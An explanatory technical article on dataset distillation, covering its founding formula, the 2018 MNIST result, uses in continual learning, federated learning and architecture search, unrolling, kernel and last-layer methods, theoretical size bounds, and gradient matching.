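# Dataset distillation: replacing a training set with a small synthetic one

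## What dataset distillation is and what a distilled set is for

Dataset distillation is a machine learning technique that replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. An algorithm computes the values in each synthetic example so that a model trained on the small set performs nearly as well as one trained on the full data. Researchers also call the task dataset condensation, and they call the small set a "distilled set" or "condensed set". Most of the work concerns images. In the experiment that founded the field, ten synthetic images replaced sixty thousand real ones.

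In ordinary training, the training set is a list of examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "ship". A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a score for each possible label. A loss function measures how far those scores are from the right answer. Training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. Each step computes the loss on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This often takes tens of thousands of steps. The trainer then measures accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training.

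In ordinary training the examples stay fixed and the weights change. Dataset distillation changes the examples as well.

### The goal as a formula

Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the real training set, with $N$ examples, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the distilled set, with $M$ examples, where $M$ is far smaller than $N$. Training a network $f$ on the real set gives weights $\theta^{\mathcal{T}}$, and training it on the distilled set gives weights $\theta^{\mathcal{S}}$. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, write the aim as a near-equality:

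$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^{\mathcal{S}}}(x),y)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^{\mathcal{T}}}(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $P$ is the distribution of real examples. The model trained on the small set should have about the same loss on new real images as the model trained on the large one.

That states a wish and gives no way to reach it. The version that an algorithm can work on, which Liu and Du (2025), in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, treat as the founding formula of the field, is a minimization:

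$$\mathcal{S}^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_K)\big],\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_k)$$

Here $L_{\mathcal{T}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{S}}$ are the average losses over the real and the distilled set, and $\eta$ is the step size. The right-hand part is the inner loop, which draws random starting weights $\theta_0$ and takes $K$ gradient steps using only the distilled set. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which measures the resulting network's loss on the real data, changes the pixels of the distilled images to lower that loss, and repeats with new random weights. Finding how each pixel affects this loss requires differentiating through all $K$ training steps. This takes a lot of computation, and most later methods are designed to avoid it.

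The formula averages over starting weights but assumes a single network design. It also has no term for how much $\mathcal{S}$ reveals about the records in $\mathcal{T}$, or for the compute needed to run the outer loop. Each of these omissions matters to some users of the distilled set and is discussed below.

### The 2018 result

*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task and reported its most quoted result. LeNet, an early image-recognition network, reaches about 99% accuracy when trained on all 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Training it on ten synthetic images, one per digit, raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 94%.

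The ten images worked only for one fixed set of starting weights, which the algorithm knew in advance. Wang and colleagues explain that the images looked like random noise because the pixels encoded information about both the digits and those particular weights, so the images did not carry over to other starting weights. When the team optimized for random starting weights, as the formula above requires, 100 images gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across 200 new networks. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of colour photographs, 100 images gave 54% with fixed starting weights and 37% with random ones, compared with about 80% for the full data.

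For anyone who plans to share the distilled set, the 79.5% is the relevant figure. It is only 2.4 points above the 77.1% from training on the average of the real images of each digit. Learned images had a much clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, where the averages gave 22.3%. With the same network and the same 100-image budget on MNIST, Zhao and colleagues later raised the random-start result to 93.9%, varying by only 0.6 points.

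### Model distillation and coresets

The name comes from model distillation, also called knowledge distillation, in which a network already trained on the full data (the teacher) supplies outputs that a second, usually smaller network (the student) learns to copy. Dataset distillation instead produces a small dataset, which can then be used to train a network of any size. In their 2023 review *Dataset Distillation*, which shares its title with the 2018 paper, Yu, Liu and Wang point out that "data-free" model distillation is similar because it also creates synthetic examples, since the original data are no longer available. But it starts from a teacher rather than a dataset, usually needs a great many examples, and discards them once the student is trained.

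The other closely related method is coreset selection, which chooses a small subset of the real examples to stand in for the whole set. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable, so people use rules of thumb. Herding picks real images whose average is close to the average of their class, and K-Center picks images spread out so that no example is far from a chosen one. Distillation is more flexible than selection because it can adjust every pixel, and the resulting images need not look like anything recognizable. It also takes more computation, and careful tests are needed to determine whether it improves accuracy enough over a good coreset to justify this. A coreset consists of actual records, so it can't be used when the records are confidential.

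Distilled images also differ from the output of an image generator, although some distillation methods use generators as a tool. Generators are trained to produce realistic images. Zhao and colleagues trained a small one and found that its images were about as useful for training as randomly chosen real images. On CIFAR-10, training on ten generated images per class gave 27.9% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for ten condensed images per class.

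### Budgets, labels and benchmarks

The standard measure of a distilled set's size is images per class (IPC). The user fixes it in advance, usually with the same number for every class, as *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) describes. Most early papers used 1, 10 and 50. The same IPC can mean very different degrees of compression across the standard datasets.

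| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Training images | 10 IPC as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 10 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 100 | 50,000 | 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | a reduced version of ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 2% |
| ImageNet-1K | full-size photographs | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 0.8% |

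IPC counts images but not the data in their labels. This was harmless when every image had a hard label, which only names one class. A soft label gives a probability for every class, for example 80% cat, 15% dog and the rest spread over other animals. On ImageNet-1K, each soft label is a list of a thousand numbers. Soft labels usually come from a teacher model trained on the real data, so distilled sets that use them also rely on model distillation. Liu and Du credit soft labels with much of the progress on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet-1K.

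Most low-resolution results come from one small network called the ConvNet. It has three blocks, each with 128 small filters, a normalization step, a simple nonlinearity and a pooling step that shrinks the image, and a single classification layer follows the blocks. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported its size as about 320,000 weights in *DC-BENCH*, a benchmark of distillation methods, and added a fourth block for Tiny ImageNet. The choice of network limits accuracy. Trained on all the data, the ConvNet reaches about 85% on CIFAR-10 and only about 40% on Tiny ImageNet, so matching full-data training on these benchmarks means matching those figures, which better networks easily exceed.

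### Storage, and the case for a set over a model

The reasons for wanting a distilled set have hardly changed since the field began. *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026) lists shorter training, less storage, less data to transmit, and keeping the original data out of training. Researchers test distilled sets most often in continual learning and architecture search.

Storage is the simplest of these goals. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so a distilled set at 10 IPC holds 307,200 numbers, about 500 times fewer than the roughly 154 million in the full training set. But the ConvNet has almost exactly that many weights, so somebody who wants one trained ConvNet could store the network itself in about the same space and get 85% accuracy instead of 45%. The distilled set is worth storing only if someone is going to train again, whether that means training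 a different network, many networks, or an existing network that must also absorb new data.

A distilled set saves compute overall only if the training runs that use it save more than making it took. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) notes that text distillation still lacks real applications that account for the total compute these methods use.

### Memory for continual learning

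In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is rehearsal, which keeps a small memory of old examples and mixes them into later training. Because the memory is tiny and the old data are gone, each stored example has to hold as much information as possible. The other demands are mild, since the examples only have to work for the one network that trains on them throughout.

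Zhao and colleagues tested this by training on three collections of digit images in sequence: SVHN (photographed house numbers), then MNIST, then USPS (postal digits). They took an existing rehearsal method with a memory of 10 images per class and replaced its real images, selected by herding, with condensed ones. Without knowledge distillation, average accuracy over all three tasks after the third stage was 2.3 points higher with condensed images. The advantage shrank when they turned on the original method's knowledge distillation, which penalizes the network for drifting from its earlier predictions. The experiment is small and all three tasks use the same ten digits, so it supports only the modest claim that condensed examples make somewhat better memories than selected ones.

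Newer work has pushed in the same direction on harder problems. *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough*, from *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough* (2026), hmm.

[Correction: the sentence above beginning "*Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough*" is a drafting slip and should be struck. The text continues here.]

In *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough* (2026), a network learns the classes of ImageNet-1K in groups, with a memory of 200 to 1,000 images in total, at most one per class. Distilled images beat randomly chosen real ones at every memory size. The benefit depends on the distillation method, since a memory built with an older one stopped improving as it grew, much as the random one did. In *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026) keep a single synthetic example per class, while methods that select real examples often need more than 20. They also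 store one average feature vector per class and generate variations of the stored examples during training.

### Sharing data and sending less of it

A hospital that cannot release its scans might release a distilled set made from them. The set must not reveal anything about any individual patient, and this requirement matters more than accuracy. A set whose images look unlike real scans does not necessarily meet it. *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (2026) claims protection only "to some extent", and the privacy experiments need their own section.

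Sending less matters most in federated learning, where several parties train one model together, keep their data to themselves, and exchange only messages such as weight updates. A party can send a few synthetic examples instead of an update. The set must be smaller than the update it replaces and take little enough computation to make on the sender's own machine, perhaps a phone. It only has to work for the recipient. Yu and colleagues describe a scheme that ties each synthetic example to one specific set of network weights, so an eavesdropper without those weights cannot reproduce the result. Dependence on known starting weights made the 2018 images unsuitable for general use, but it is an advantage here.

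### Cheap repeated training

Architecture search means trying many network designs and keeping the best, which normally requires training every candidate on the full data. Training them on a distilled set instead could take less compute. The candidates may all score badly this way, as long as they rank in the same order as they would after training on the full data.

Zhao and colleagues built 720 variants of the ConvNet by changing its width, depth, normalization, nonlinearity and pooling. They trained each one on 100 condensed CIFAR-10 images and ranked them by accuracy on 5,000 held-out real images. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the one from full training for the ten best variants, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.79 for the condensed set and about −0.2 for real images chosen either at random or by herding.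 The search took 18.8 minutes, compared with 8,604.3 minutes (six days) on the full data. Making the condensed set took about 50 more minutes, roughly as long as training four variants in full, so the method saves time when there are five or more variants to compare.

A correlation over ten networks is only a rough measurement. Training on the real data for the same number of steps also found a network as accurate as the one chosen with the distilled set (84.5%, against 85.9% for the full search), although its ranking was less reliable, with a correlation of 0.42.

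Cui and colleagues then repeated the exercise on 100 designs sampled from NAS-Bench-201, a public catalogue of 15,625 larger and more modern designs with known accuracies. The same gradient-matching method scored −0.19, and all five distillation methods came out negative. Training on the full data under the same shortened protocol scored 0.75, so the protocol could separate good designs from bad ones. The designs ranked first using the gradient-matching set reached 86.4% accuracy, while a few randomly chosen real images led to one that reached 91.9%.

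Ding, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Dataset Condensation for Faster Hyperparameter Search*, trace the failure to the formula. It optimizes the set for one design, so the set can overfit that design. They replaced the objective with the thing a search needs. For any two designs $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the difference in validation loss should have the same sign on both datasets:

$$\big(L^{*}_{\mathcal{T}}(\lambda_1)-L^{*}_{\mathcal{T}}(\lambda_2)\big)\big(L^{*}_{\mathcal{S}}(\lambda_1)-L^{*}_{\mathcal{S}}(\lambda_2)\big)>0$$

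$L^{*}$ is the loss on held-out data after training. The method learns a synthetic validation set whose loss moves in the same direction as the real loss when the design changes. On 100 designs from NAS-Bench-201, the rank correlation was 0.74, compared with −0.21 for ordinary gradient matching. The chosen design reached 92.9% accuracy, against 91.3% for a random subset and 93.5% for the best available design. The gain over the random subset was only 1.6 points because most designs in the catalogue are decent.

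Other methods have narrowed the gap without changing the objective. The set in *Dataset Distillation via Adversarial Prediction Matching* (2023) ranked these designs about as well as 20 passes over all of CIFAR-10, with a correlation of roughly 0.5 and in a tenth of the time. On sensor recordings of human activity, *ShapeCond* (2026) compared 432 networks and reached 95.26% accuracy using 60 condensed samples, against 96.12% using the original 5,878. These accuracies don't show how well the condensed samples preserved the networks' ranking.

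### Choosing the goal first

A practitioner therefore has to decide what the distilled set is for before choosing a distillation method, starting with which networks will train on it. If only one known network will, as is often the case in continual learning, the set can be fitted closely to that network. The same close fit is a defect when the set is used to search over network designs. *DIVER* (2026) attributes this fit to optimizing pixels directly, which favours patterns that suit the network used in distillation.

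A distilled set for public release must work from any starting weights, but if two machines already share a model, the set can be tailored to that model's weights.

Confidentiality can conflict with accuracy as early as initialization. Yu and colleagues note that most methods start the outer loop from randomly selected real images and then adjust them. This is convenient if the distilled set stays in the laboratory, but a hospital that plans to publish its set would be releasing images that began as a few of its patients' scans.

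## Learning the images by differentiating through training

The most direct way to make a distilled set is to treat the trained weights as a function of the synthetic images and apply the chain rule. Wang and colleagues began with the shortest possible inner loop, a single training step from known starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\tilde\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal S}(\theta_0)$$

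The synthetic images $\mathcal S$ and the learning rate $\tilde\eta$ are both unknowns. The outer loop looks for the values that give the updated network the lowest loss on real data:

$$\mathcal S^{*},\tilde\eta^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathcal S,\tilde\eta}\;L_{\mathcal T}\big(\theta_0-\tilde\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal S}(\theta_0)\big)$$

One round of the outer loop runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of real images.
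2. Take the training step on the synthetic images, which gives $\theta_1$.
3. Measure the loss of $\theta_1$ on the real batch.
4. Send the gradient of that loss back through the training step, to find how each synthetic pixel and the learning rate affected it.
5. Move the pixels and the learning rate slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The labels stay fixed, because a class name cannot change by small amounts.

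Step 4 takes the most computation. The training step contains a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for each weight changes as each pixel changes. For the ConvNet and 100 CIFAR-10 images, a full table of these would have about 100 billion entries. Automatic differentiation software computes the product of this table and the loss gradient without building the table itself.

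To make the images work from random starting weights, Wang and colleagues averaged this objective over many starts, as the field's founding formula does. Each round samples between 4 and 16 starting networks, takes the step from each and adds up the losses. For several training steps, every step $i$ gets its own small batch of synthetic images and its own learning rate:

$$\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i-\tilde\eta_i\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal S_i}(\theta_i)$$

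The 79.5% on MNIST quoted earlier came from a sequence of ten such steps with ten images each, repeated three times. With the same number of images, many small steps did far better than one large step.

### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight $\theta$, which predicts $\theta$ for every input, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the real data have two targets, 2 and 4. Under squared error the best weight is 3. The distilled set is one synthetic target $\tilde t$, and a training step on it gives

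$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta(\theta_0-\tilde t)=(1-\eta)\,\theta_0+\eta\,\tilde t$$

With a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the new weight is half of $\tilde t$, so the ideal synthetic target is 6. No real example has a target close to 6, but the synthetic target has to be that large because the step moves the weight only halfway to it.

The outer loop converges to this value. If $\tilde t$ starts at 2, training gives $\theta_1 = 1$, where the slope of the real loss is $1-3=-2$. Raising $\tilde t$ raises $\theta_1$ by half as much, so the gradient with respect to $\tilde t$ is $-2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$. With an outer learning rate of 1, the target moves to 3, then 3.75, then 4.31, and continues rising towards 6.

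If the model starts from 1 instead, the same synthetic point takes it to 3.5. The point also fails if training continues, since a second step takes the model from 3 to 4.5 and further steps bring it closer to 6. The point therefore works only for one starting value and one number of steps. If the start is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the learning rate stays at 0.5, the best compromise is a target of 5.5, which takes the model to 2.75 from 0 and to 3.25 from 1.

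With a learning rate of 1, the term containing $\theta_0$ disappears, so a synthetic target of 3 works from any starting point and for any number of steps. This is one reason to learn the learning rate together with the data.

### The linear-regression bound

With more than one weight, a learning rate alone can't erase the start. Wang and colleagues worked out what it takes for linear regression, where a model with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights. Let $X$ be the $N\times D$ matrix of real inputs and $t$ the real targets, and let $\tilde X$ ($M\times D$) and $\tilde t$ be their synthetic counterparts. One step on the synthetic data gives

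$$\theta_1=\Big(I-\frac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\Big)\theta_0+\frac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde t$$

If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, exactly one weight vector $\theta^{*}$ minimizes the real loss. For $\theta_1$ to equal $\theta^{*}$ whatever $\theta_0$ was, the matrix in front of $\theta_0$ must be zero:

$$\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X=\frac{M}{\tilde\eta}\,I$$

The right-hand side has rank $D$. The left-hand side has rank at most $M$, because $\tilde X$ has only $M$ rows. Hence $M\ge D$.

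The bound is easy to reach with $D$ synthetic inputs. Each input is 1 in a different dimension and 0 elsewhere, its target is the best weight for that dimension, and the learning rate is $D$. The dataset is then a list of the model's weights. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 examples, compared with 100 at 10 images per class.

The synthetic set has to be that large almost entirely because the starting weights are unknown. When $\theta_0$ is known, one synthetic point is enough, with $\theta^{*}-\theta_0$ as its input and a target chosen so that the step has the right length. For a linear model that starts from arbitrary weights, taking more steps doesn't reduce the number of points needed. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the synthetic inputs, so with fewer than $D$ of them, the weights keep their random starting value in at least one direction.

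The bound applies to a linear model that must reach the exact optimum from every possible start. Neural networks usually start from small random weights drawn from one known distribution, and users are content with good accuracy. Later methods reach about 70% on CIFAR-10 from new random starts with 100 images, far fewer than the bound's 3,072. Wang and colleagues took the bound as a sign that any small distilled set will fail from arbitrary starting weights, which is too pessimistic for neural networks.

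The bound does carry over as a rule of thumb, in that fewer images are needed when the starting networks have more in common. Wang and colleagues therefore distilled images for networks that already had useful weights. They adapted a fixed AlexNet, an older image classifier, from ImageNet pretraining to the PASCAL-VOC photographs with one synthetic image per category. It reached 70.8%, against 75.6% after fine-tuning on the full dataset and 19.4% with one random real image per category.

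### Memory and instability in long unrolling

A network usually needs hundreds of steps to get the most out of a distilled set, and differentiating through all of them ("unrolling" the inner loop) is hard. Feng, Vedantam and Kempe (2023), in *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation*, analysed why. For $K$ steps, the effect of the distilled set on the final weights is

$$\frac{d\theta_K}{d\mathcal S}=-\eta\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\;\Bigg[\prod_{j=i+1}^{K-1}\big(I-\eta H_j\big)\Bigg]\frac{\partial^2 L_{\mathcal S}(\theta_i)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\mathcal S}$$

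where $H_j$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights at step $j$. Each term of the sum is the influence of the data at one step, carried forward through all the later steps.

Memory use grows with $K$ because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every step. For a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the first layer of the ConvNet alone produces about 13 million numbers, and the computer must store these and the other layers' outputs for every step.

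The instability comes from multiplying these factors together. In the one-weight example each factor was $1-0.5$, so the influence of early steps died away. A network trained from scratch also passes through regions where the loss curves downwards, so the Hessian has negative eigenvalues and some factors exceed 1. A factor of 1.05 repeated over 120 steps multiplies to about 350, while 0.95 shrinks to 0.002. When Feng and colleagues unrolled 120 steps on CIFAR-10, the size of the outer gradient varied greatly with the random starting weights.

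The methods in the rest of this section keep the original objective, the loss on real data after training, but handle the inner loop differently. Gradient matching, described in the next section, uses less compute and replaces the objective with a different one.

### Replacing training with a formula

Some models need no training steps because a formula gives the trained result. Kernel ridge regression is one of them. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The model predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), a method that first appeared in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020), puts this formula in place of the inner loop:

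$$L(\mathcal S)=\tfrac12\,\Big\|\,y_t-K_{ts}\,(K_{ss}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,y_s\,\Big\|^2$$

Here $y_t$ and $y_s$ are the real and synthetic labels, $K_{ts}$ holds the similarity of every real image to every synthetic one, and $K_{ss}$ holds the similarities among the synthetic images. The expression after the minus sign is what a model fully trained on the synthetic images predicts for the real ones. It contains no starting weights, learning rate or training steps, and with 100 synthetic images the only matrix to invert is 100 by 100. The outer loop updates the synthetic pixels, and optionally the synthetic labels, by gradient descent on $L$.

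As the number of units in each layer goes to infinity, a neural network trained by gradient descent behaves like kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks* (Nguyen, Novak and colleagues, 2021) used the kernel of a ConvNet much like the standard one. Kernel regression on ten synthetic images (1 IPC) classified CIFAR-10 with 64.7% accuracy, and at 10 IPC it reached 75.6%. Every entry of the similarity tables for such a kernel takes a lot of computation, so the work used hundreds of processors per run and thousands of GPU hours.

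These accuracies are for the kernel model, but people want to train real networks. A ConvNet with layers 1,024 filters wide reached 62.7% when trained on the best KIP set at 10 IPC. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, tried KIP sets on the usual width of 128 filters and got 57.6%. With one image per class the drop was steeper, from 49.9% to 38.3%. Some loss is expected in theory, since the formula describes an infinitely wide network. But width doesn't explain everything, because on CIFAR-100 the narrow network did better than the wide one (32.8% against 28.3% at 10 IPC).

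Learning the labels along with the images consistently improved the kernel model, but long runs with learned labels made the sets worse for finite networks. Labels still matter a great deal. In a variant called Label Solve, Nguyen and colleagues left real images unchanged and computed the best labels for them with a formula. At 10 IPC, this gave 53.6% accuracy with the kernel and 49.3% with a wide network.

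### Training only the last layer

KIP's kernel is expensive and describes a network nobody trains. Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022), in *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, kept the formula and replaced the kernel. Their method, FRePo, splits an ordinary network into a feature extractor and a final classification layer. It freezes the extractor for a moment and asks which synthetic data would best train the last layer on top of it. That is a regression problem with an exact solution, and the similarity of two images is just the product of their feature vectors:

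$$K^{\theta}_{ts}=f(X_t,\theta)\,f(X_s,\theta)^{\top}$$

Here $X_t$ and $X_s$ are the real and synthetic images, and $f(X,\theta)$ is the table of features that a network with weights $\theta$ computes from the images $X$. Computing the outer gradient now requires differentiating through one pass of the network and a small matrix inversion.

With a single frozen extractor, the synthetic data would risk overfitting to it, so FRePo keeps a pool of networks at different stages of training. In each round, it picks one at random, updates the synthetic images and labels with the formula above, and then trains that network for one ordinary step on the updated set. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the network with a freshly initialized one.

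Zhou and colleagues report that FRePo needs about 100 times less training time and 10 times less memory than earlier methods. It reached 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class, and 7.5% on ImageNet-1K with one image per class, where random real images gave 1.1%. Zhou and colleagues also ran membership inference tests on its sets, which bear on privacy. FRePo still does best with wide networks, because the regression works poorly when there are few features. When Feng and colleagues retested its sets on the standard narrow ConvNet, accuracy with 10 images per class fell from 65.5% to 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.4% to 22.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

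### Unrolling a random window

Feng and colleagues returned to unrolling and repaired it. An existing remedy, truncation, trains for the full number of steps but sends the gradient back through only the last few. This saves memory and removes the longest products of Hessians. On CIFAR-10, truncation steadied the gradient and sped up early progress, but it performed worse than full unrolling in the end because the early steps, when a network changes fastest, never influenced the images.

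They fixed this by varying where the window falls. In each round, they draw a random training length, train a new network for that many steps, and backpropagate through only the last part. For 10 IPC on CIFAR-10, the maximum length was 120 steps and the window was 40, so a round might cover steps 1 to 40 or 63 to 102. Over many rounds the windows cover all of training, and no product has more than 40 factors. Randomizing the length without truncating backpropagation left the gradients as unstable as before and gave lower accuracy than full unrolling. Sliding the window steadily forwards or backwards also worked less well than placing it at random.

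The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC, where the standard ConvNet reaches about 85% on the full data.

| Method | Inner loop | Standard ConvNet | Wider ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | gradient through every step | 62.4% | – |
| KIP | formula for an infinitely wide network | 57.6% | 62.7% |
| FRePo | formula for the last layer | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Random window | gradient through a random stretch of up to 40 steps | 69.4% | 71.0% |

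Images distilled with the random window on the narrow network also do well on the wide one, which weakens the claim that accuracy has to come from wide-network approximations. But with one image per class on Tiny ImageNet, the random window reached 20.1%, while a method by Loo and colleagues that treats the inner training as a convex problem reached 22.4%.

Feng and colleagues also found that the images in a distilled set depend on one another, so a subset can train a network poorly. Five images per class taken from a set of 50 per class trained a network worse than five random real images per class. Someone who needs several sizes would have to distil each from scratch. Feng and colleagues instead build the set in blocks of five images per class, holding earlier blocks fixed or nearly fixed while learning the next. The first blocks then form a usable set, however many are taken, with little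 loss of accuracy.

### How small a distilled set can be

Since 2023, theorists have studied how many synthetic points are enough. Their answers differ enormously, mainly because they use different models and define success differently.

Izzo and Zou (2023), in *A Theoretical Study of Dataset Distillation*, proved that training a generalized linear model on a single synthetic point can give exactly the same model as training on any number of real ones. For linear regression, they also constructed a set that reproduces the trained model under any regularizer chosen without looking at the data. This set needs one point per input dimension, the same number as in Wang and colleagues' bound. They showed that similar constructions are impossible for logistic regression.

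Chen, Huang and Weng (2024), in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression*, fixed the regularizer in advance and showed that one point per class is necessary and sufficient for linear ridge regression, so CIFAR-10 takes 10 points instead of 3,072. This is consistent with the earlier bound because ridge regression has one solution whatever the starting weights, and the other 3,062 points were needed only to cancel the effect of those weights. Their method computes the points directly from the trained model, 15,840 times faster than KIP on CIFAR-100.

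The result extends to kernel models whenever every possible feature vector corresponds to some input. Deep nonlinear networks that expand their input generally lack this property, so one point per class is not enough for them. The general guarantee requires one point per feature. The ConvNet has 2,048 features for a CIFAR-10 image, so it would need about 205 images per class. Those images would reproduce only the last layer, with the features held fixed.

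For kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*, tied the size to the data's effective degrees of freedom:

$$d_\lambda=\sum_{i}\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+n\lambda}$$

The $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix of the $n$ real points. In $d_\lambda$, a strong pattern in the data counts as nearly 1 and a pattern weaker than the regularization counts as nearly 0. There is a distilled set of order $d_\lambda\log d_\lambda$ points that trains a model whose predictions differ from the full-data model's by at most $8\lambda$ in mean squared error. The proof works with almost any synthetic inputs because the labels are solved for, much as in Label Solve, so it gives little information about what good images look like.

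None of these results involve training by gradient descent. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) analyses distillation for a two-layer network of width $L$ trained that way, where the target depends on only $r$ hidden directions in the $d$-dimensional input. Distillation finds those directions, and the synthetic set needs on the order of $r^2d+L$ stored numbers, up to logarithmic factors. With $d=1{,}000$, $r=5$ and $L=10{,}000$, $r^2d+L$ is 35,000, while the network has about 10 million weights. The set can therefore be much smaller than the model it trains, unlike in the linear case.

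The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a polynomial target, so its application to photographs is a hypothesis. Kinoshita and colleagues support it with published estimates that MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 have about 13, 19 and 26 intrinsic dimensions. They note that accuracy with 500 distilled images falls as the estimated dimension rises (98%, 82% and 54%). This is weak evidence, because there are only three datasets and they also differ in many other ways.

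For one fixed training setup, *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation* (Luo and Xu, 2025) bounds the gap in error between training on the synthetic set and training on the full data. The bound is a floor plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of synthetic examples, so quadrupling the set halves only the second term. The accuracies from Feng and colleagues roughly follow this shape. On CIFAR-10 they fall short of full-data training by 32, 16 and 10 points at 1, 10 and 50 images per class, and a curve of this form through the first two gaps gives about 11 points at 50.

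If the set must serve a whole family of setups, such as different networks and optimizers, the part of the gap above the floor grows instead as

$$\sqrt{\mathcal H/M}$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different setups. Going from 10 such setups to 100 doubles $\mathcal H$ and therefore doubles the size needed for the same gap. That fits the failure of small sets in architecture search, where one set has to serve many designs. The proof assumes that training steadily shrinks the difference between two runs, and the exploding gradients that Feng and colleagues measured suggest that real networks break this assumption, at least early in training.

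## Matching gradients at each training step

Instead of unrolling training, Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients from the synthetic and real images at each step. If the gradients match at every step, a network trained on either set follows the same path to the same final weights.

### From matching weights to matching gradients

The derivation starts from the end of training. Small differences in the weights of a smooth network cause small differences in its predictions, so a good distilled set should lead to weights $\theta^{\mathcal S}$ close to the weights $\theta^{\mathcal T}$ that the full data produce. With $D$ as a measure of distance, the goal is

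$$\min_{\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E_{\theta_0}\big[D\big(\theta^{\mathcal S}(\theta_0),\,\theta^{\mathcal T}(\theta_0)\big)\big]$$

This version still needs the whole inner loop, and $\theta^{\mathcal T}$ is hard to reach because it may lie far from the starting weights, with poor local minima in between. *Effective Dataset Distillation for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting with Bi-dimensional Compression* (2026) points out that training on synthetic data often converges to a different minimum, so moving the weights directly towards $\theta^{\mathcal T}$ is ineffective.

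Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the two networks to stay close throughout $K$ steps of training:

$$\min_{\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}D\big(\theta_t^{\mathcal S},\theta_t^{\mathcal T}\big)\Big]$$

Suppose each network takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\theta^{\mathcal S}_{t+1}-\theta^{\mathcal T}_{t+1}=\big(\theta^{\mathcal S}_t-\theta^{\mathcal T}_t\big)-\eta\big(\nabla L_{\mathcal S}(\theta^{\mathcal S}_t)-\nabla L_{\mathcal T}(\theta^{\mathcal T}_t)\big)$$

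If the networks have the same weights at step $t$, the first bracket is zero, and only a difference between the gradients can separate them. In preliminary experiments, the weights trained on synthetic images tracked the others closely, so Zhao and colleagues assumed that the two coincide at every step. One network is then enough, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}D\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal S}(\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal T}(\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

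When the algorithm updates the images, it treats $\theta_t$ as a constant, even though earlier versions of the images helped produce it, so it doesn't have to unroll the training steps. It still needs the second derivatives that relate pixels to a gradient, but only for one step, without a chain of Hessians from earlier steps. Distilling CIFAR-10 to 10 images per class took 105 minutes and 1.4 GB of memory, compared with 214 minutes and 3.2 GB for Wang and colleagues' method on the same network. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.1% against 36.8%.

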